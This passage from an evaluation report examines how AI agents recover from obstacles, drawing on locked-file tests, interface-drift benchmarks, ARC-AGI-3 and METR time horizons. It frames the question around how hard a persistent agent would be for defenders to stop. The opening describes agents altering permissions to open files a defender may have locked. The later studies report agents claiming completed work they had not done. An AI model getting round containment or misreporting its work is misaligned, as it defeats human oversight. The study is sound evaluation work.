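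When agents were allowed to alter permissions, the strongest one, DeepSeek-V4, went from solving 9.7% of the tasks where it was denied access to a file to solving 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 0% to 4.2%. A test that blocks the most direct solution would therefore badly underrate DeepSeek-V4's capability.

Whether an agent should open a locked file depends on why the file was locked. Here the lock was planted to simulate a fault, not to keep the agent out, but a defender trying to contain an agent might set the same permission. A recovery rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. A tester could run the task with an accidental lock and again with a note saying that the owner restricted the file on purpose, then compare how often the agent opens it under each condition.

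## Do agents cope with changed interfaces?

Agents usually succeed less often when an interface is disrupted or redesigned, even if the task stays the same and people can still do it. Unlike a corrupted tool result, a changed interface still works, but a control such as the Save button may have moved. Testers have difficulty telling whether an agent failed to see the change or saw it and failed to revise its plan.

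### How an agent uses a screen

Suppose the new service in the records job has no bulk upload, so the agent has to type each record into a web form. At each step, the model receives a screenshot, a text outline of the page's buttons and fields, or both. Its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, such as a click 640 pixels across and 410 down, or on item 14 in the outline.

A small redesign can disrupt an agent entering a record in a form, even though the task stays the same. If the Save button moves, a click at its old position may hit nothing, or hit Delete. If the field "Client" becomes "Account holder", an agent looking for "Client" won't find it. A pop-up can cover the form and block the click, and a new menu can add a step before the agent reaches Save.

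### Pop-ups, delays and misleading labels

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 172 tasks on copies of real websites and 35 tasks in five Android apps, with and without 42 kinds of disturbance. Six agents ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at a task, with at most ten steps per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded.

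All seven did worse with the disturbances. OpenManus, a web agent, lost the smallest share of its successes (13.8%). These four agents show how much the losses varied:

| Agent | Platform | Success without disturbance | Success with disturbance | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | 85.6% | 71.4% | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager | Web | 31.3% | 17.9% | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Android | 40.0% | 25.7% | 35.8% |
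| AppAgent | Android | 40.0% | 8.6% | 78.6% |

The two Android agents performed equally well on undisturbed apps, but when the interfaces changed, one agent's performance dropped twice as much as the other's. The difference between them was only six of 35 tasks.

The kind of disturbance mattered too:

| Kind | Example | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | An incoming call interrupts the app | 35.3% |
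| Logical | Labels mislead or contradict each other | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | A control responds in an unexpected way | 23.1% |
| Visual | The text shrinks, or a cookie banner covers the page | 16.0% |

Blurring and greying the page barely lowered the agents' success rate, but incoming calls lowered it to zero. That drop may amount to only about two tasks per agent, because the 35 mobile tasks cover seven disturbances, or about five tasks each, and the agents solved only 40% of mobile tasks without disturbances.

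The ten-step limit also causes some recoveries to count as failures. In one shopping task, an agent clicked a misleading banner and landed on a page reading "You are hijacked!". It revised its plan, searched the page's source code for the product, and eventually got back to the normal search, but it ran out of steps and scored zero. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within ten steps, so the limit was fair to someone who avoided the banner.

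### Seeing or replanning?

Visual disturbances harmed performance the least, which suggests that agents have less trouble seeing what is on the screen than acting on it correctly. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent may recognise everything on the screen and still act on an outdated assumption about what its last action achieved. But their categories don't separate the two problems cleanly. A cookie banner counts as visual, although the agent has to both see it and decide to close it.

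How an agent receives the page also affects how well it copes. Under visual disturbances, an agent called Browser-Use lost 41.4% of its successes, while OpenManus, which gets no screenshots, lost only 6.2%. Pale text can't confuse an agent that never sees the colours, so the smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean OpenManus is better at replanning.

Keeping the model fixed and changing the interface is more informative. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs, most of them modelled on different eras of the web, and set the same 231 goals in each. People succeeded 97.1% of the time in every design. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the designs when it worked from screenshots with numbered buttons, a spread of almost 19 points. When it read the page as text, the spread was 7 to 8 points. The goals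 and the model were the same, so the extra variation came from the input format.

Gemma-3 12B showed almost no such difference, with a spread of about 7 points either way. The share of the loss due to visual perception therefore depends on the model. Both of these models are far weaker than the leading ones.

### The same task on ten people's phones

An interface can also differ depending on who owns the phone. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) filled ten simulated apps with content to suit each of ten fictional users. The menus and buttons stayed the same, but the posts, songs, chats and other items changed. Each user's phone had the same 30 kinds of task, such as opening a saved note or playing a recent song. Half of the tasks targeted an item planted on every phone, and the other half targeted an item from the user's own content. Six open models attempted all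 1,200 tasks.

On average, the agents completed 50% of the tasks. Success rates ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users, a gap of 9.3 points. For the planted items, which allow the fairest comparison, the gap was 6.9 points. That is weak evidence of a real difference between users, because there were only 360 runs per user and ten equally difficult phones could differ by that much just because of the random order of their lists.

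Depending on the model, agents completed only 16.7% to 25.8% of tasks for all ten users, which is a stronger sign of unreliability. If the phone's content made no difference, that share would be close to the average success rate of 50%. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because half of the targets differed between users. Training one model on examples of these tasks raised its average success rate from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share it completed for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20.0%.

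Agents often opened the wrong item. In one run, the agent stopped scrolling too early and opened a post with a similar title. In another, the agent confused two videos and chose the wrong one, although the right one was already on the screen. Neither agent had an earlier plan that it needed to change. Park and colleagues also found that the completion rate for individual steps was about 12 percentage points lower on screens with personal content. Those steps mostly involve finding something in a list, which may simply be harder than pressing a fixed button.

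### Tools that change without an error

An agent that calls a programming interface doesn't need to see a screen, so its failures reveal more about checking and replanning. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built small online services in two versions that differed in one detail. In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames that field "guests". For its next meeting, the agent receives an up-to-date definition that lists "guests", but writes "attendees" anyway. The service accepts the request and ignores the unknown field. The agent reports that it has scheduled the meeting, but the saved event has no participants.

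In other cases, a number changed its meaning. For example, priority 1 went from highest to lowest, and incomplete documentation said only that priorities run from 1 to 4. Six models, none of them among the strongest available, attempted each task with different experience:

| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the same version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
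| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with none. In at most 6% of runs, agents with any experience looked at the documentation before acting. With complete documentation, agents still reported that the task was done at the end of 347 of the 348 failed runs.

Most of these agents could fix the mistake once they checked the saved result. Telling agents to read back the result raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of model calls. Telling them that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%.

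Training on an old interface can do similar harm. When Ishmam and Marino trained a small model on the oldest website designs, its success rate on the modern design was 9.7%, compared with 18.8% without the training.

Agents handle changes more easily when they get feedback that a request is outdated. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed fields, left the old names in the tools' descriptions and added similar-looking tools. Giving a small model a checker's report of exactly what was wrong with its request raised accuracy on one benchmark from 59% to 79.5%, while retrying alone raised it to 61%.

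Real tools also change without notice. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), version 1.3 of GitHub's tool server makes new code repositories public by default, while version 1.4 makes them private. An agent used to version 1.4 could therefore publish private code if it connected to a server still running 1.3. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, carried out a request that changed data in read-only mode, contrary to its stated behaviour. A later version refuses the same request, although the definition that agents see is unchanged.

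### A paired test

These studies suggest a paired design, in which the same agent pursues the same goals under the old and new interfaces, and so do people. It needs two scores:

change in success = success with the new interface − success with the old one

extra steps = (steps taken − fewest needed) with the new interface − (steps taken − fewest needed) with the old one

The second score uses only tasks that the agent completed both times. Suppose a redesign affects 100 form-filling tasks. On 80 of them the text becomes paler, and on the other 20 the Save button moves into a menu, which lengthens the shortest route from 10 steps to 11.

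| | Agent A | Agent B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with the old interface | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Completed with the new interface | 64 | 64 | 95 |
| Paler text (80 tasks) | 48 | 64 | 76 |
| Moved button (20 tasks) | 16 | 0 | 19 |
| Steps per success, moved button | 14 | none | 11 |

Both agents lose 16 points. Agent A loses them all on the pale text. It still finds the menu as often as it used to find the button, but takes three extra steps to do so. Agent B has no trouble reading the pale text but never finds the menu. If every other success takes 10 steps, A averages 11 steps per success and B averages 10, so B looks more efficient only because it never completes a task that needs a detour. Similarly, in RealGUINoise, Self-Operating Computer strayed furthest from its undisturbed route and succeeded most often, while AppAgent strayed least and succeeded least often.

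The human comparison shows whether the redesign made the task harder for everyone. A redesign might also make the task easier. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) ran the same tasks on four releases each of six desktop applications, and agents did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all 12 pairings of model and application. With one model, the success rate in the mapping program QGIS rose from 33% to 65%.

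As in the rule-change tests, fresh copies of the agent can serve as controls for copies that practised on the old interface. Running the agent again with a text outline of the interface instead of screenshots would help show how much of the drop in performance comes from errors in visual perception.

Changing one thing at a time also helps. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) can replace a pop-up calendar with a typed date field and leave everything else the same. It takes its results from the website's log, which is more reliable than the agent's report. One agent reported finishing every task when it had completed 59%.

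The tasks must also include inputs that produce a wrong result if the agent ignores the change. The date 05/05/2024, for example, reads the same whether the day or the month comes first. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured this problem in programs repaired after software updates. Checks on typical inputs passed 41% of the possible wrong repairs. Adding one input chosen from the update's release notes cut that to 6.5%.

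### What a low score says about risk

These obstacles are realistic, since an agent on a harmful course would use many of the same websites and tools as everyone else. It would also know its goal, unlike an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions. But a low score is not very reassuring if the agent failed mainly because it couldn't see the page well. Better vision, or access to the page as text, could remove that weakness without making the agent better at replanning. A single instruction from the user to check the result could also remove much of the weakness that Xu and colleagues found.

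Disturbances can also make agents less safe. In RealGUINoise, Claude Computer Use avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of undisturbed runs but only 78.6% of disturbed ones. Unsafe outcomes include being lured to the "hijacked" page, so the drop is evidence about accidents and manipulation more than about an agent's ability to persist in a harmful plan.

The most relevant figure for that ability is the success rate on tasks where the old route no longer works, measured when the agent has text access and is told to check results. In the example, this rate is 80% for Agent A and zero for Agent B. But a redesign normally leaves another route to the goal, whereas a defender who finds an agent in a system will try to close every route.

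## What do unfamiliar interactive games measure?

Unfamiliar games measure how well an agent works out the rules and goal of a small, stable world by acting in it. In ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of this kind, the leading agents went from almost total failure in March 2026 to near-perfect scores in September. This is good evidence that they can learn new rules quickly, but weaker evidence about how they would cope with false information, permanent damage or somebody trying to stop them.

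### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Unlike an agent facing a redesigned website, an agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has to work out what it is trying to do. The prompt says only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between actions, so the agent can think for as long as it likes. The only sign of success is that the next level appears.

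*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that its games require: exploring, building a model of what actions do, working out what counts as winning, and planning how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games. Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations, 55 are semi-private and used to test models that run on their developers' servers, and 55 are fully private and used for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

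### A walk through one game

In the public game ls20, the player moves around a map with a key that has to match an exit door. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version with eight levels (the current one has seven):

- Level 1: the player learns to move, finds an object that changes the key's shape, and takes the matching key to the door.
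- Level 2: the player has a limited number of steps, and pellets on the map now refill them.
- Level 3: the key also needs the right colour.
- Level 8: the player can see only part of the map.

The player has to discover all of this by experiment. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) shows how an agent might begin a map game. Software that analysed the grid identified a blue and orange square as the likely player and a yellow bar as the likely display of moves left. It suggested pressing one arrow key to check. The agent pressed "up", an object moved up by one tile, and the status display changed.

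A player who has learned to match only the shape will get stuck on level 3. The old plan no longer reaches the goal, so the colour rule is an obstacle in the same sense as the new date format in the records job.

### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions the agent took with the number a person needed:

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores (20 ÷ 40)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 4%. Official tests stop an agent at five times the baseline, so a completed level scores at least about 4%, and an unfinished level scores zero. An agent that beats the baseline can score over 100% on a level. The paper gives the maximum as 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%.

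Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 3 counts three times as much. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the overall score is the average of the game scores.

This scoring method can give similar scores to very different agents. Suppose a game has six levels. Agent A matches the human baseline on the first three and never solves the fourth, so it scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or 29%. Agent B solves all six but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline, so it scores 25%. Agent A scores higher, although only Agent B got past every obstacle. An evaluator worried about a persistent agent therefore needs the number of levels completed as well as the score.

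The score also excludes thinking, because only moves in the game count as actions. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a person's attempt.

### Which people set the baseline?

The baseline was originally the second-best human result on each level. ARC Prize later replaced it with the median, partly because one lucky player could set an unfair standard, and at the same time raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the two changes together added only about half a percentage point to scores. The April 2026 version of the paper, which lists the launch scores, already uses the median (the third-fastest of four or five finishers), as does the later comparison of Astra with people.

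The human data come from a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco, though the April paper reports 486 participants across 414 candidate games. Participants were paid about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and the organisers didn't mention AI.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each one. Across the 25 public games, however, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the public game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

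The median also includes only people who completed the level. A score of 100% therefore represents the pace of a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than typical human performance.

### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, give these scores for the later models on the semi-private games:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard scaffold | Highest listed score |
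|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two Astra models got their highest scores with a scaffold that preserves their hidden reasoning between moves. The results page doesn't list the scaffold that produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%.

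ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from a run at maximum reasoning effort that scored 98.6%, not from the 99.9% run. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games.

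It is not clear how much of the rise came from practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train models on many lookalikes. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's jump to 30%, and The Decoder suggests targeted training as one plausible cause. Astra couldn't have got its score on the semi-private games by memorising solutions to the public ones, but a model could have practised the general routine of testing each key, finding the object it controls and looking for a target.

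### How earlier models failed

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 replays of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution to each game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

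Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the bat-and-ball game Breakout and scored zero.

The third failure is the most relevant to adaptability. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. This success made the belief seem correct. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

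Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to others. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 noted that movements were mirrored, but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

Some of this drifting may have been due to forgetting. OpenAI found that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. GPT-5.5's reasoning is also harder to study because it returned none in the official tests, so the analysis relies on separate runs in which it was asked to describe its thinking.

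The models may also have had trouble reading the grid, which they receive as 4,096 colour codes in text, while people see a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance. *ARC-AGI-3* says that perception is not the limiting factor, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with a specialised scaffold. That evidence is not decisive, because the scaffold let the model use code to extract information from past grids, which may have helped it read the grids as well as plan.

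### What Astra did differently

Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols. In s5i5, where the player adjusts the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)" to record which cells to click for two of the controls. It wrote its plans in the same shorthand, listing in order which mechanisms to extend or shorten and to what length. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes, but found Astra's more precise and denser with information.

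These notes address the failure seen in cd82 because they connect each action to its effect and each effect to a plan, but nobody has shown that the notation caused the high scores. With the standard scaffold, Astra could carry forward its visible notes but not its hidden reasoning, and it scored 62.7%, so the notes alone were evidently not enough for a near-perfect result.

In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to solve tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols. One program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Regularly checking predictions this way could have caught Opus's false theory in ka59 or the misfiled dates in the records job. ARC Prize cautions that results from this setup reflect the model and its tools together.

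### Do the games test adaptability?

Unfamiliar interactive games plausibly measure how well an agent adapts to unanticipated obstacles, because the player has to find the goal itself, its first theory is often wrong, and new levels expose the mistake. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent won the first level of the game wa30 by treating it as a game about pushing boxes, then lost the second level by using the same approach. ARC Prize argues that agents at work will face the same demands when they meet unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools. The analogy is plausible, but it comes with no data linking game scores to success at work.

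New levels don't always overturn what the player has learned, though. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* says they often invalidate earlier rules, but *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tells its agents that later levels often extend earlier mechanics instead of replacing them. In ls20, the shape rule still holds when colour is introduced, so the player only has to add to what they know. The start of a new level also cues the player to look for changes, much like the warning that raised agents' scores in ToolMaze. In the records job, the agent gets no such cue from the new service at record 20,001.

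A high score may also reflect good first guesses. An agent that understands a level immediately has nothing to recover from, just as some agents in the records job avoid the date change by luck. Astra's low action counts could mean that it corrects its mistakes quickly or that it makes few of them. Testers could separate the two by finding the levels where the agent's first stated theory was wrong and reporting how many of those it completed.

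The design of the games also leaves out much of what makes real obstacles hard:

- **The rules are deterministic.** The same action in the same state always has the same result. An agent never has to decide whether a failure is temporary and worth retrying, and the design has no counterpart to a tool that returns plausible but false data.
- **The goals are closed.** Every level has a definite winning condition, and people have shown that every game can be won. An agent is never right to give up, so the test says nothing about knowing when to stop.
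- **Losses are reversible.** After a "game over", the agent can restart the level from exactly the same state, at the cost of some actions. An agent that has filed thousands of dates wrongly can't reset the customer database.
- **No opponent responds to the agent.** A patrol in tu93 follows fixed rules, so an agent can learn them. A defender who sees an agent get round one block can think of another.

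Determinism also makes the games easier to search. In a 2025 competition on a preview version, the winning program had little understanding of the games. It learned which actions changed the screen and took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The designers later excluded levels that random play could solve too easily, and the scoring penalises wasted actions. But an agent taking a harmful course of action might be able to search in the same way wherever failed attempts have no consequences for it.

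ARC Prize acknowledges most of these limits. It says that the test is tightly bounded, with "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", and doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. It also doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the symbolic modelling impressive in an early response, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but says the key question is how robust it is. Marcus expects many problems on open-ended tasks.

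When the best agents can keep their reasoning, their scores are also now too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The remaining gaps with the standard scaffold may partly measure how well a model takes notes. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027 that will focus on agents' ability to invent new ideas. It may be useful for measuring research ability, but it would still lack opponents and irreversible losses.

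### Do other unfamiliar games give the same picture?

Jin and colleagues had models write text games for one another. Three of those models also have official ARC-AGI-3 scores: Claude Opus 5 (30.2%), GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (3.3%). In a rough comparison, their results in the text games are compatible with that order.

The nine models in that study did much better than models did on ARC-AGI-3, winning roughly 80% of the text games even without hints. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because the text games were scored by wins, while ARC-AGI-3 squares the agent's efficiency. The text games also described the situation in words. A low ARC-AGI-3 score in the summer of 2026 was therefore poor evidence that a model would fail in unfamiliar games generally.

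OpenAI also cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is a single demonstration, and the model could have read a great deal about the original game. Still, the same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so an evaluator who relied on that score alone would have underestimated what it could do in a new game.

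## Does success on long tasks show recovery from obstacles?

Success on a long task shows that an agent either avoided obstacles or overcame them, but it doesn't show which. The best-known measure of such success is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Two agents can have the same time horizon even if one overcomes most of the obstacles it meets and the other overcomes none but meets fewer. Their results would diverge if someone put more obstacles in their way.

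### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick out a certain type of file from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longest is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, which takes a person about eight hours.

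Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeded in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks without timed attempts.

Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer. Their formula is equivalent to this:

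probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the fraction in brackets is 1, so the probability of success is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. Each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from four to eight.

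By this method, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also excludes work that is long only because it is repetitive, such as copying 40,000 customer records, which many people could divide among themselves. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. This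 is a good reason to expect long tasks to require some recovery from obstacles.

### What changed in the failed runs

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, a better ability to adapt to mistakes, better logical reasoning and better use of tools. Part of their evidence is a reading of 63 failed runs, 31 by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model:

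| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The fall in blind retrying from 12 to 2 is hard to attribute to chance, and a test of adaptability should catch this behavior. But giving up too early is also a failure to adapt, and it accounted for half of o1's failures, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The newer model may have partly replaced blind retrying with giving up too early.

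The counts can't settle this because they include only failures and don't show how often either model met an obstacle and overcame it. The two sets of failures also come from different tasks, since o1 succeeded at more tasks and failed on harder ones. Both models are now several generations old.

Kwa and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of obstacles when they scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. These are features that are common in real work but often missing from test tasks, such as limited resources, a novel situation, or an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They struggled particularly when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given. Newer models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half.

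A changing environment probably produces more obstacles, so the lower scores on messy tasks suggest that agents often fail to overcome them. However, messiness also covers features that make a task harder without blocking the agent's plan. Newer models could have improved on messy tasks by recovering more often or by making fewer mistakes that required recovery.

### Why the score can't separate avoidance from recovery

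A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that a task has n steps. At each step the agent meets an obstacle with probability q, and it overcomes any obstacle it meets with probability r. One obstacle that it doesn't overcome ruins the run. The chance that a given step ruins the run is then q × (1 − r), so the chance of getting through all n steps is:

probability of success = (1 − q(1 − r))^n

Suppose a careful agent and a resilient agent each attempt 50-step tasks. The careful agent meets an obstacle at only 1% of steps, perhaps because it plans well, but never recovers from one. The resilient agent meets obstacles at 5% of steps and overcomes 80% of them. Both therefore have a 1% chance per step of failing the task, so both complete about 61% of their runs. They also have the same 50% horizon, about 69 steps.

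Then someone adds obstacles that no amount of care can avoid, at a further 5% of steps:

| | Careful agent | Resilient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles per step, before | 1% | 5% |
| Obstacles overcome | 0% | 80% |
| Success over 50 steps, before | 61% | 61% |
| Obstacles per step, after | 6% | 10% |
| Success over 50 steps, after | 5% | 36% |
| Horizon, after | 11 steps | 34 steps |

The careful agent now almost always fails, while the resilient one still succeeds more than a third of the time. A defender who revokes passwords and closes accounts adds obstacles of this kind, so an evaluator who knew only the original scores could not tell which agent would be harder to stop.

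Testing the agents on more tasks wouldn't tell them apart, because at every task length the success rate depends on q and r only through the product q(1 − r). An evaluator could test both agents on thousands of tasks, from five steps to five hundred, and get identical curves.

Growth in time horizons is ambiguous in the same way. If the resilient agent's successor overcomes 90% of obstacles instead of 80%, its horizon doubles. The horizon also doubles if the successor still overcomes 80% but meets half as many obstacles. Time horizons can therefore grow whether agents get much better at recovery or don't improve at it at all.

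Success is some evidence of recovery if the tester knows that some obstacles were unavoidable. An agent that succeeds in 61% of 50-step runs has about a 1% chance of failing at each step. If at least 5% of steps contain an obstacle, the agent must be overcoming at least 80% of them. So a long debugging task is good evidence of recovery if the tester can show that nobody could finish it without hitting several dead ends. METR describes its long tasks in roughly these terms, but the description is general and doesn't give the number of obstacles.

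The model leaves out that real obstacles come in clusters, that some mistakes can be repaired much later, and that recovering takes effort the agent could have spent elsewhere. Including these complications would add unknowns, and we can't determine even the two unknowns in the simple model from a single success rate.

### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model of METR's results in 2025. In Ord's reading, an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that it has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then falls by half over each equal stretch of time, like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the time horizon is the half-life:

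probability of success = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

The step model gives the same curve if every step takes a person equally long. In this model, a constant hazard could come from a steady rate of mistakes that the agent can't fix, or from a higher rate of obstacles if the agent overcomes a fixed share of them.

Ord's curve and METR's agree at the horizon but differ away from it. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, and with β set at 0.86 so that the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% one, they give:

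| Task length | METR's logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 64% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 20 hours | 12% | 0.1% |

With a constant hazard, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long, which suggests that success falls more gradually than it would under a constant hazard. This isn't conclusive, because their 80% figures come from a fitted logistic curve and depend partly on its shape.

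Recovery at a fixed rate makes success fall more slowly as tasks get longer but doesn't change the shape of the curve, so a gradual fall alone is not evidence of recovery. The shape changes if the recovery rate changes during the task. An agent that learns how a system works might overcome later obstacles more easily, so its hazard would fall and it would do better on very long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. An agent that loses track of what it has tried would do worse than predicted.

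Success can also fall gradually without any recovery, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest. It completes half of all tasks that take 2.4 hours. A single half-life of 2.4 hours would predict 10% success on eight-hour tasks, but this agent completes 25% of them, because it still completes half of the easier ones.

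METR's data point towards this explanation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all of these tasks had the same hazard and GPT-5 attempted each one six times (METR's current practice), all six attempts would have the same outcome on only 3% to 7% of tasks.

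The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome. The figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and the model's chance of success were set by the task's length.

Whether an agent fails seems to depend much more on the particular task than on bad luck. Perhaps each task has a few decisive obstacles that a given agent either can or can't get past. If so, an average recovery rate would hide which obstacles the agent nearly always overcomes and which it almost never does, and the second group would be more useful for a defender to know. But consistent results don't prove that there were any obstacles. An agent that always fails might lack some piece of knowledge, and one that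 always succeeds might have an easy route.

### METR's November 2026 update

By 2026 the best agents could complete most of METR's tasks. METR had enlarged the set in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The larger set was adequate for only a few months, and METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on it.

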